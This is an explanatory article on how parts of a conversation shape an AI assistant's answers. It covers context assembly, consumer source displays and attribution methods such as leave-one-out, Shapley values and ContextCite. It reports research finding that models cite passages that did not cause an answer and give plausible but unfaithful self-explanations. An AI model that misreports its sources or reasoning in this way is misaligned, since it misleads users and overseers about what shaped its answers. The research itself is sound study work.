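# Seeing which parts of a prompt or conversation shaped an AI assistant's answer

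## What it means for part of a conversation to shape an answer

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude combines a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, with software that feeds text to the model. The model receives the user's latest message along with instructions from the company, notes kept from past chats, files, search results, and everything the user and assistant have written so far. All of this text is the *context* of the answer, and each message in it, whether from the user, the assistant or an outside tool, is a *turn*. Any part of the context can affect the answer, but the answer rarely shows which part did. Researchers try to find out by removing parts and measuring the change, inspecting the model's internal calculations, tracing information back through earlier turns, or asking the model. Whether they succeed depends on what "shaped the answer"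 means, and the phrase has several meanings.

A user asks an AI assistant for a dinner plan. The user mentioned a nut allergy early in the chat. A saved memory from months ago records that the user is vegetarian, and a later turn in the chat repeats it. The user has also asked for short answers in their custom instructions, which apply to every chat. The assistant suggests a chickpea and spinach curry with rice and toasted pumpkin seeds, in two sentences. The allergy may have kept cashews out of the dish, or the recipe may never have had any. The curry may be meatless because of the memory, the later turn, or the fact that many quick curries are meatless.

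### How the context is assembled

The model processes a conversation as one continuous sequence. OpenAI (2025) published Harmony, the format used by its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. Each message in Harmony has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. If instructions conflict, the roles take priority in that order. System messages hold basic settings such as the date, and developer messages hold what most people call the system prompt. Special markers show where each message starts and ends. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues writing from there.

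Some earlier text is removed before the model writes its next answer. The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI tells developers to discard that reasoning once the model has given a final answer, unless it involves tools. The answers themselves stay in the conversation. So if the assistant considered the nut allergy in its reasoning about lunch but didn't mention it in the suggestion, the user's original remark is the only mention of the allergy left when the assistant suggests dinner.

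Users mostly can't see the start of the sequence. Claude's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt. Anthropic publishes the wording on its *System prompts* page, but for current models it gives only one version, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. The software developer Simon Willison noted in April 2026 that the published text also leaves out the tool descriptions the model receives.

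Information about the user can also shape an answer. ChatGPT applies custom instructions to all chats, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. The effect of memory is harder to predict. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists several sources that can inform a personalised answer, including past chats, saved memories, library files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT can also remember things without being asked to, and OpenAI gives "I'm vegetarian" as an example of a preference that should carry over. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process has condensed many conversations into a running picture of the user since 2025, and that the company rebuilt its memory system around this process in 2026.

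Embrace The Red's 2025 security blog post *How ChatGPT Remembers You* gives an idea of how much text this can add. When prompted to list its own instructions, ChatGPT produced dated memories, inferred preferences, the user's side of about 40 recent chats, and details such as screen size and dark mode use, all apparently inside the system prompt. ChatGPT may have reproduced some of this inaccurately, and its memory system has changed since.

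A memory can be saved in a user's account without being included in the context. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, only when relevant material is likely to improve the answer. The "vegetarian" memory could therefore appear on the settings page without affecting the dinner plan. It could also affect the plan indirectly. ChatGPT may use a dietary preference to word a web search, in which case the plan is vegetarian because the search returned vegetarian recipes.

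A model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a long conversation nears that limit, some products replace earlier turns with a summary, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls compaction. After compaction, the nut allergy reaches the model only if the summary includes it, even if the user can still scroll up and read the original remark.

### From context to answer

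The model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, using the whole context and whatever it has already written of the answer, and the software then draws one token according to those probabilities. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set this out formally. In slightly simplified notation, with X for the context and r₁, r₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, each token comes from

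rᵢ ~ p( · | X, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an answer of ordinary length that product is minute, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, the *log-probability*, which turns the product into a sum.

Every token in the context enters this calculation. Language models usually use the transformer design, which can relate any token in the context to any other, as Anthropic describes. That the allergy was in the context is therefore poor evidence that it shaped the answer, since everything else was there too.

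Because the model's answer depends on a random draw, the same context can yield a curry on one run and a lentil stew on the next. If someone deletes the vegetarian memory, asks again and gets the stew, the deletion may not have caused the change. One remedy is to ask many times with and without the memory. Another is to hold the original answer fixed and compare its probability under the two contexts. Suppose the model gives "chickpea" a probability of 0.30 with the memory and 0.05 without it. Deleting the memory lowers the log-probability by about 1.8, which is a clear effect even though "chickpea" was never certain.

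### Influence and support

A part of the context *influenced* an answer if changing or removing it would have changed the answer or its probability. *Context attribution* means scoring the parts of the context by how much each influenced an answer or a *span* (a continuous stretch of text) within it. A passage *supports* a statement if it gives reason to believe the statement, whether or not the model used the passage. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the search for causes "contributive" attribution and the search for support "corroborative" attribution. The influence of training data is a separate question, because training data acts through the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed before the conversation began.

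A document can support an answer without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the assistant retrieves a document that says it is Berlin, answers "Berlin", and cites the document. The citation is correct, but the model would almost certainly have written "Berlin" without the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, where the answer comes from the model's weights and the model attaches a passage that agrees. They count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A reader cannot tell which kind of citation this is, because the answer and the citation look the same either way.

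Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a passage can also cause a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads the passage and writes something false. An assistant that told the user to leave out nutmeg because of the nut allergy would be making this kind of mistake, since nutmeg is not a nut.

Researchers have not settled how often citations misstate where a claim came from. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built for answering from retrieved documents, pasted them into other documents and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was a relevant one that the model had previously left uncited. The test assumes that the pasted words don't otherwise change how the model arrives at its answer, which Wallat and colleagues acknowledge they could not verify. *Attributable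 Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), a controlled reproduction, planted four words at a time and found lower rates in its baseline model: about 14% of cited sentences on two sets of questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a fourth. The prompt and scoring were the same for all four sets, so the several-fold variation came from the material.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether a model's claims came from the retrieved passages. They replaced a value, typically a year, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the true value had drawn the claim from its weights. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from the weights, and the share tended to rise with model size within one model family. The four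 larger models still gave citations for 89% to 100% of those claims, about the same rate as for claims that did come from the passages. An automatic check of whether the cited passage supported the claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart. These models are much smaller than the ones behind consumer assistants, so the percentages may not apply to those assistants. The support check would probably still fail, because a model that picks a passage to match its answer will pass any test of whether the two match.

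### Faithfulness and plausibility

Explanations in words raise the same problem. Asked why it chose the curry, the assistant may give a *self-explanation*, such as that the user is vegetarian and allergic to nuts. The *faithfulness* of a self-explanation is how closely it matches what produced the answer, and its *plausibility* is how much it convinces a reader. The distinction predates chat assistants. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two. The reply about the curry is highly plausible, since the user did say both things and the dish fits both. But it is unfaithful if the model would have proposed the same curry without any mention of diet or allergy. A faithful explanation might seem much odder, such as one that attributed the choice mostly to the word "quick" in the request.

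Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning just by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without them does not prove faithfulness either. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to catch errors, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when someone acts on the stated reasoning itself, as when a judge reads why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

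Jacovi and Goldberg also held that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will diverge from that process somewhere, and a single counterexample is little evidence of whether the explanation is good enough to use. Papers on current models still take this view, including *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Researchers have been slower to apply it in evaluations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that research on language models' self-explanations mostly tested whether the explanations convinced people.

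### Unit, output and comparison

Even after we define influence, which part of the context mattered still depends on how we divide the context, which feature of the answer we want to explain, and what we substitute for the part we are testing.

The unit being scored can be a document, a turn, a sentence or a word. If the early turn read "My oven is broken, my sister is coming, and I can't eat nuts," a high score for the whole turn would not show whether the oven or the allergy led the assistant to suggest a stovetop curry. Scoring by sentence would not help, because the turn is a single sentence. Single words are often too small a unit, because removing "can't" leaves "I eat nuts," which adds a new claim instead of only removing information.

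Attribution depends just as much on which part of the output is being explained. The request for brevity may explain most of the difference between a two-sentence plan and a full page, but none of the difference between chickpeas and lentils. It should therefore score low in an attribution for the word "chickpea" and near the top in one for length. Length belongs to no particular span, so measuring the request's effect on it requires generating new answers and comparing them. For factual claims, it helps to examine a small part of the answer. Abbas and colleagues tested how well various scores distinguished claims that came from the passages from claims that came from the model's weights, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact token in dispute scored 0.79 on average. The same comparison over the whole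 sentence scored about 0.7, because most words in a sentence are unrelated to the disputed fact and dilute the signal.

Comparing answers with and without one part of a conversation can miss that part's influence if another part contains the same information. In the dinner plan, the memory and a later turn both say the user is vegetarian, so the curry stays if only one of them is removed. Tested one at a time, neither seems to have influenced the answer, but removing both may change the curry to chicken. Abbas and colleagues found the same problem with retrieved passages. Removal, which researchers call *ablation*, can leave a claim almost as probable as before if another passage or the model's weights can supply it, even when the model used the removed passage.

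Replacing a part instead tests whether the new text can override other information the model has. If the later turn said "I've started eating meat again", the model would have to choose between it and the old memory, and a switch to chicken would show that the turn can override the memory. The result also depends on the replacement. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by 2 to 5 years, one of their models kept the original date in 4.6% of cases; when they moved it by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3%. In about a quarter of cases, their largest Qwen model gave the false value but also stated the true one and objected to the source, which it would have had no reason to do with the unedited passages. Rewording is a smaller change, and it separates the effect of a fact from the effect of its phrasing. If "I'm vegetarian" becomes "I don't eat meat or fish" and the plan changes consistently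 over repeated runs, the model was responding to more than the user's diet.

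## What consumer assistants show their users

As of 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all point to some of the personal information behind a reply, though each does it differently. For example, if an assistant suggests chickpea curry because of a saved "vegetarian" memory, the user may see that memory listed beneath the answer, a mention of the diet in the answer itself, or neither, depending on the product.

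### ChatGPT

ChatGPT began listing past chats as sources in January 2026. On 5 May, OpenAI added *memory sources*, which cover other kinds of stored information and work with every ChatGPT model (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). When ChatGPT personalises a reply, a Sources list may appear below it. According to OpenAI's help page on memory, by late October the list could include a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or an email from a connected account. The user can open an item, correct or delete a saved memory, delete a chat, or mark a source as relevant or not relevant. People with a shared link to the conversation don't see the list.

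OpenAI warns in both places that the list may not show every factor that shaped an answer. In the announcement, it gives the example that ChatGPT may show some of the most relevant past chats instead of all the ones it searched and referenced. A user therefore can't assume that a chat missing from the list played no part in the answer.

An OpenAI demonstration shows how hard it can be to trace a detail in an answer. It compares two models' answers to a question about new tea places to try. GPT‑5.5 Instant's answer opened with two of the details it drew on: the user often goes to Asha Tea House and seems to prefer Taiwanese teas to sugary boba. Later, it recommended a café for relaxing after a climb. The older model's answer also included a place to unwind after climbing, although OpenAI describes that answer as taking into account only that the user lives in San Francisco. Both models may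 have had a record that the user climbs. A Sources list might include a chat about climbing, but OpenAI describes no way to connect an item on the list to a phrase in the answer.

The settings also contain a memory summary, a general description of what ChatGPT may use to personalise replies. Users can correct it by typing into it or by highlighting a passage to change. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The summary also does not record what ChatGPT used for any particular answer.

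Some users also get an option called "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to a piece of information less often but leaves the original chat, file or email in place. OpenAI does not specify whether the option also prevents ChatGPT from using the information without mentioning it, such as by leaving meat out of a dinner plan because of the user's diet.

ChatGPT's newer memory system, which keeps a running summary of the user, may also make sources harder to show, because a sentence that condenses thirty conversations has no single origin to link to. An entry in the older list of saved items, such as "is vegetarian", is easy to display as a source, and some users can still switch back to that list.

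In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT can use safety-relevant context even if the user has turned memory off. OpenAI's help page does not mention notifying the user when this happens.

Memory sources seem to have changed little since. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for mid-August to the end of October 2026 list personalised temporary chats and a Privacy Center that links to existing settings, but no change to memory sources. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes OpenAI's entries, lists no such change up to 2 December either.

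### Gemini and Claude

On 14 January 2026, Google announced an optional feature that lets Gemini use a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search data. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the app, wrote that Gemini "will try to reference or explain the information it used" from these sources. If it doesn't, the user can ask.

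The same model therefore writes both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation may not show what actually shaped the answer. ChatGPT's list might be more reliable if the software compiles it from a log of what entered the context, but OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT chooses the items, and the model may help choose them.

Google's promise to reference or explain information also covers only part of what Gemini can use. Google's *Personal Intelligence* page from July 2026 lists custom instructions, past chats and connected apps among the things Gemini may draw on, but the promise still applies only to "your connected sources". By that month, the feature had reached eligible users worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

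Woodward gives the example that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course and infer that they love golf, when they go because their son plays. If the person knows that Gemini has made this inference, they can correct it. Knowing that it came from photos also lets them see how Gemini might misread their other hobbies.

Gemini users can turn Personal Intelligence off for a single chat, or regenerate one reply without it. But Google explained on a help page in March 2026 that Gemini can still use earlier parts of the chat afterward. For example, if Gemini has already mentioned the user's trip to Oklahoma in a reply, the trip stays in the context. To remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, the user has to both disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains the information, because Gemini can find it again in either place.

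Claude handles past chats and memory separately. On paid plans, Claude can search a user's old conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that each search appears in the chat as a tool call, a record that the assistant used an outside function. When Claude refers to an old conversation, the user sees a citation that links to it. If no search call appears, the user has some reason to think that Claude didn't search old chats for that answer, although its memory may still contain information from them.

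That memory consists of short files on separate topics, which Claude updates during conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that the settings list everything Claude remembers and that users can read, edit or delete each file. This is a stronger commitment than OpenAI makes for its memory summary. But Anthropic does not describe any display of which topics Claude used in a given answer, so a user who reads the whole memory still can't tell whether the line about vegetarian food influenced the answer about the curry.

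Claude does not save health information to memory unless the user turns on a setting that allows it. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude would then take into account when suggesting recipes. By default, a nut allergy that the user mentioned in another chat would probably reach the dinner plan only if Claude searched that chat. If the setting is on, a notice appears each time Claude saves something on a sensitive topic. The notice shows what Claude will remember, but not when Claude later uses the information.

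Claude's current system keeps memories after the user deletes the conversation they came from, whereas the previous version removed them. ChatGPT also stores saved memories separately from chats. After deleting a chat, users can still read the memories that came from it but may no longer be able to check the words that led to them.

### Copilot and Meta's assistants

Microsoft's documentation for its consumer Copilot describes no feature that shows which saved memory or activity shaped an answer. The privacy page for the version released on 18 August 2026 explains how to view saved memories, delete them, or stop Copilot from saving more. Copilot can also personalise answers using a person's activity on Bing, Edge and MSN, unless they turn that off. For Microsoft 365 accounts, Microsoft's memory page states that saved memories "become part of the context" Copilot uses. A "Memory updated" notice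 appears when a user asks Copilot to remember something, but the page describes no notice when Copilot draws on the memory later.

The version for work and school accounts shows more. Its answers have citations next to the text and a Sources button that opens a full list. Microsoft tells these users that they have "complete visibility into the sources Copilot referenced". This claim is bolder than OpenAI's, but it covers only the sources Copilot referenced, and an answer can depend on other things. Microsoft says Copilot can also get information from Copilot Memory, but its instructions for reviewing sources mention only files and emails.

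Meta's assistants can draw on a particularly wide range of personal information. Meta AI began remembering details from private chats on WhatsApp and Messenger in late 2024, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). It also personalises replies using location, age, gender and interests. Meta infers interests partly from the posts and ads people view on its other products, so a restaurant suggestion could depend on an ad the user has forgotten seeing.

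In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that carries out tasks such as sending email and booking travel. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises a "complete audit trail" of what Muse has done and plans to do, and says users can tell it to forget things. Muse can suggest a dinner-party menu and remember friends' dietary restrictions, including details the user mentioned only once. The audit trail should show any invitations Muse sent, but the announcement describes no record of why it chose the menu. On 2 December OpenAI gave its agents, called dots, a similar Activity view that shows what a dot is doing, has done and is monitoring.

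### What the displays leave out

The table compares what the companies' pages describe. "None described" means the documentation describes no such feature, though one may exist.

| What a user might want to see | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Copilot (consumer) | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information behind an answer | Sources list of past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails; may be incomplete | Gemini "will try" to mention what it used from connected apps | Visible searches of past chats, with links to those chats | None described | None described |
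| What the assistant has stored | Memory summary, which may omit details; list of saved memories for some users | Past chats and connected apps | Full list of memory topics, which users can edit | Saved memories, which users can delete | "Forget" command; log of actions |
| Influence of earlier turns in the same chat | None described | None described | None described | None described | None described |
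| Influence on a single sentence | None described | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Relative weight of each item | None described | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Effect of the company's hidden instructions | None described | None described | None described | None described | None described |

Because of these gaps, the user could not trace much of what may have shaped the dinner plan. The nut allergy came up earlier in the same chat, so a list of memories and past chats would not include it. The custom instruction asking for short answers could appear under Sources, but the user would not learn that it affected the length and not the ingredients. Even when users can read the hidden instructions, as they can with some of Claude's, they can't tell which ones affected a particular reply.

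Even when an item appears in a list of retrieved information, the list shows only that it was available to the model, not that it changed the answer. If the "vegetarian" memory appears under the curry, it was probably in the context, but the list would look the same whether or not the memory affected the dish. None of the companies describes comparing answers with and without an item to find out.

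The "relevant" and "not relevant" buttons let users tell ChatGPT whether an item bears on the question. They don't show whether the item changed the answer, since a memory can be relevant without affecting it.

The lists are still useful. A person who started eating meat again last year can spot an outdated memory that they don't eat meat listed under a dinner plan and delete it, whether or not it affected that plan. Someone who wants to know why ChatGPT keeps avoiding chicken can start with the three or four items on the list instead of searching several years of conversations.

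### Where the memories come from

When a saved memory appears as a source, users may also want to know how it got there. The *provenance* of a piece of information is the chain of earlier turns through which it reached an answer. For a memory, that chain includes the point when the assistant decided to save something and chose the wording.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this using the records of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them for research. The researchers found the log entries that recorded a change to memory and traced each one to the user message just before it. This gave them 2,050 memories from 1,058 conversations. Fifteen users had none.

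By the researchers' count, ChatGPT created 96% of these memories without being asked. They searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found a request in only 84 cases. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the search would have missed requests phrased differently, and the phrases they list are all English, while 48 of the users lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Still, unless the search missed a great many requests, ChatGPT usually saved memories without being asked.

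The study also reports that 84% of the memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said. Dash and colleagues measured this indirectly, by calculating the average share of words in each memory that also appeared in the user's messages and earlier memories. When they compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%. Adding more text inevitably raises the overlap somewhat, because there are more words to match. Earlier memories are also partly ChatGPT's own wording, so a new memory that repeats an old one scores well even if the old one was wrong.

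In a second test, based on meaning, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's full history. It judged 77% to be directly stated or paraphrased, 14% to be logical inferences, 5% to be weakly supported and 4% to be unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 ratings by hand and agreed with the model about 94% of the time. Some memories got low ratings because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see, so the share with no basis may be smaller than 4%.

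The examples show how a memory can differ from what the user said. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been making a playlist for someone else. Another asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation. ChatGPT saved that the occupation was now creative director of a sustainable fashion brand, which seems to have come from its own reply. If either memory later appeared under Sources, the user would see a statement about themselves or their work that they had never made.

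These figures describe individual saved memories, so they may not apply to ChatGPT's newer, continually revised summary. The study also does not test whether any saved memory affected a later answer.

### Web and document citations

A citation beside a sentence is more specific than a list of sources below the whole answer, but the model may still have added it after writing the sentence.

Wallat and colleagues distinguish several ways that systems add citations. Some systems write an answer from the model's weights and then look for pages that agree with it. Others give the model the pages first, but add the citations in a separate step after it has finished writing. In both designs, the citations can't reflect how the model arrived at the answer. A model that writes citations along with its answer could cite what it used, but nothing guarantees that it will. Command R+, the model they tested,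 predicts which documents it should cite before it starts writing the answer.

Wallat and colleagues' test with pasted phrases also included documents that Command R+ had already cited for something else. The model cited these documents for the pasted phrase in 55% of cases, even though phrases of two to four tokens, such as "Emperor penguin", are not evidence for any claim. The researchers call their evidence limited because it comes from one model and one set of questions.

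In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) altered the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to find the components that determine whether it adds a citation. They found that the model relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the document refer to the same person or thing. A model that works this way would tend to cite a page about Berlin for any statement about Berlin. Larger commercial models may use better cues, but nobody outside the companies can inspect them in the same way.

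Training a model to search well does not seem to stop it from attaching citations after the fact. Developers now often train search agents by rewarding correct answers. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* compared three such agents with the model they were built from and found that the agents attached citations after the fact about as often as the model did, with one doing slightly worse. This makes sense because an agent that already knows the answer earns the same reward whether or not it used the page it cites.

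Citations also cover only a small part of what an assistant retrieves. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in data from the products themselves, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of about 1.2 million search results. The share was 19.9% for Claude, 34.1% for DeepSeek and 1.8% for Grok. In separate tests of the underlying models, Grok-4.3 cited 25.5% of its results, so a product's low rate may depend as much on its settings or the questions people ask as on the model. Readers can't tell whether an uncited result had no effect, supplied a figure, or changed which pages the assistant treated as reliable.

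The same data show a smaller discrepancy in the other direction, since about 5% of the web addresses that ChatGPT cited were not among its search results. Some of these may be pages that the user supplied or that ChatGPT reached by following a link.

Citations may be attached to the wrong parts of an answer, so counting them can make an answer look well sourced when its main claim has no citation. Wallat and colleagues describe a reply to a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The model cited several documents for the title and for the fact that the book is a novel, but none for "three months", the only thing the user had asked about.

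More studies have measured whether cited pages support the claims beside them, which readers can check for themselves. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two earlier evaluations. In one, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches many pages and writes a long report, to 94% for Claude with search. The other used 100 tasks based on real requests to the search assistant Perplexity, and the best system tested scored 65% on citation quality. The two evaluations used different tasks and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable.

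Longer searches may make the problem harder to notice. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated 14 models on research reports, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the facts in the report. As the models searched more, factual accuracy fell, while link validity and relevance stayed about the same. A reader who only checked that a few links opened and were on topic would not notice the decline.

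## Removing parts of the context and measuring the change

A list of memories beneath an answer doesn't show whether any of them changed it. To find out, someone who can edit the context can delete the "vegetarian" memory, leave everything else in place, and measure any change in the dinner plan. When researchers repeat this for each part of the context in turn, they call it *leave-one-out*.

Let N stand for all the parts of the context, and v(S) for the quantity of interest when the context contains only the parts in S. The leave-one-out score of part i is then

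LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

The change can be measured in the log-probability of the original answer, or in the share of newly generated answers that have some property, such as containing no meat.

By this test, most of a long context has little effect on any one sentence of an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran it on sentences written by Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and counted part of the context as relevant if removing it changed the sentence's probability by at least a factor of two. For 95% of the sentences in news summaries, at most 11 sentences of the article were relevant. For 95% of the sentences in answers based on Wikipedia articles, at most 6 were relevant, though the articles averaged about 100 sentences.

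Leave-one-out is easy to interpret, but it requires running the model once for every part, and one article in the same team's test sets had 872 sentences. It also fails when the context contains repeated information.

### When two parts say the same thing

In the dinner chat, both the saved memory and a later turn say that the user is vegetarian. Suppose the assistant suggests a meatless dish with probability 0.90 when the context contains both mentions, 0.88 when it contains either one alone, and 0.20 when it contains neither, since some quick dinners are meatless anyway. Removing the memory gives it a leave-one-out score of

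0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02

The later turn gets the same score. The two scores add up to only 0.04, but removing both mentions lowers the probability by 0.70. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the user's diet barely affected the plan.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, divides the credit differently. It adds the parts to the context one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each part makes when it arrives. With two mentions there are two orders. If the memory arrives first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.88, a change of 0.68. If it arrives second, it raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.90, a change of 0.02. Its Shapley value is the average:

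(0.68 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.35

The same calculation gives the later turn 0.35, and the two values add up to the full 0.70.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the general formula for n parts:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. In the dinner example, S is either empty or contains only the other mention, and the fraction is 1/2 in both cases.

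Shapley values always add up to the total change, provided v gives the same result each time. Leave-one-out scores can add up to more or less than the total. Naudot and colleagues describe an outcome that requires two parts. Removing either part prevents the outcome, so each gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the total effect. The Shapley value gives each part one half. *TracLLM* (2025), which introduces an attribution method for long contexts, includes a proof that a part's Shapley value stays above zero both when any one of several texts is enough to produce the answer and when all of them are needed.

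The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires a result for every possible combination of parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

The two scores also have different uses. If a user deletes the memory but keeps the later turn, the chance of a meatless plan should fall by 0.02, the leave-one-out score. The 0.35 is a share of the credit and doesn't predict the effect of any single deletion, but it is more useful to someone who wants to know why the plan is meatless.

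Neither score shows which mention the model relied on. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three questions. Removing one passage tests whether the answer needs that passage, and removing every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. No combination of removals can settle which copy the model read, because if either copy is enough, the results are the same whichever one it read.

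Yuan and colleagues also measured how common such repetition is in long documents with charts and tables. In one standard test set, 19.5% of questions had a required fact repeated outside the evidence marked by the test's creators. For financial reports, the share was 14 out of 26. One survey report gave the same percentage of voters in a chart and a sentence on both page 7 and page 34. Human reviewers rechecked a sample and found some copies that the first count had missed, so the true rates are probably higher.

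The researchers then took questions that had copies and that a model had answered correctly, and hid the marked passage. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct after this but became wrong once the researchers hid every known copy. Leave-one-out would have scored the marked passage near zero in all of these cases. The percentages are rough because each is based on only 25 to 32 answers.

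Some answers stayed the same even with every known copy hidden. This happened for 53% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 20% to 31% for three smaller open models. GPT-6.1 Sol may have learned more of the answers in training, or used copies that the annotators had missed.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many parts at once, chosen at random, and works out the individual scores afterwards. It has five steps:

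1. Split the context into d parts, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset by keeping each sentence with probability 1/2. Record the choice as m = (m₁, …, m_d), where mᵢ is 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes.
3. Give the model the shortened context and the user's question Q, and compute the probability f(m) = p(R | shortened context, Q) of the original response R. The model doesn't write a new response.
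4. Convert the probability to log-odds, g(m) = log[ f(m) / (1 − f(m)) ]. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, which suits the linear formula in the next step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 32 to 256 times, and fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the sentences that stayed:

ĝ(m) = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_d m_d

The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, chooses weights that make the sum of squared prediction errors small while also penalising the total size of the weights:

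minimise Σ [ g(m) − ĝ(m) ]² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The penalty λ pushes most weights to exactly zero. To explain one span of the response, ContextCite uses the probability of that span given the shortened context and the response up to that point. It can use the same set of runs for every span.

One example in the paper has a context of 98 sentences and uses only 32 random subsets. Normally, 32 measurements aren't enough to estimate 98 weights. They are enough for ContextCite because only a few sentences affect any given statement. The number of runs it needs grows mainly with the number of those sentences, and only logarithmically with the total number of sentences in the context.

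In that example, a user asks Llama-3-8B about the weather in Antarctica in January. Two sentences get scores of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest gets 3.06. The sentence that scores 33.9 says that monthly averages at McMurdo Station range from −26 °C in August to −3 °C in January. The model's answer gives that whole range for January alone, so ContextCite found a sentence that the model used but misread.

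ContextCite also works better than leave-one-out on the vegetarian example, because about a quarter of its random subsets omit both mentions. The table shows a linear fit to the log-odds of a meatless plan, with no LASSO penalty and equal weight on all four combinations.

| Mentions in the context | Actual probability of a meatless plan | Prediction of the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.95 |
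| Either one alone | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Both mentions get the same large weight, so the fit correctly shows that diet matters. But it predicts that deleting one mention would lower the probability by 0.18, when the real drop is 0.02. In a linear formula, each mention adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

The more often the context repeats a fact, the harder it is to measure that fact's effect. If a fact appears five times, a random subset leaves out all five copies only once in 32 tries on average, so a ContextCite run with 32 subsets might never test the model without the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear formula to fail when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few random subsets and checking how well the fitted formula predicts the model's results on them before trusting its scores.

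### How well ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures of quality. The *top-k log-probability drop* removes the k sentences with the highest scores and measures how much less likely the response becomes:

log p(R | full context, Q) − log p(R | context without the top k, Q)

A bigger drop means the method found more influential sentences. The *linear datamodeling score* tests all the scores together. For each of several new random subsets, the researchers add up the scores of the sentences that stayed to predict the probability of the response. They calculate the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. A correlation of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in the right order.

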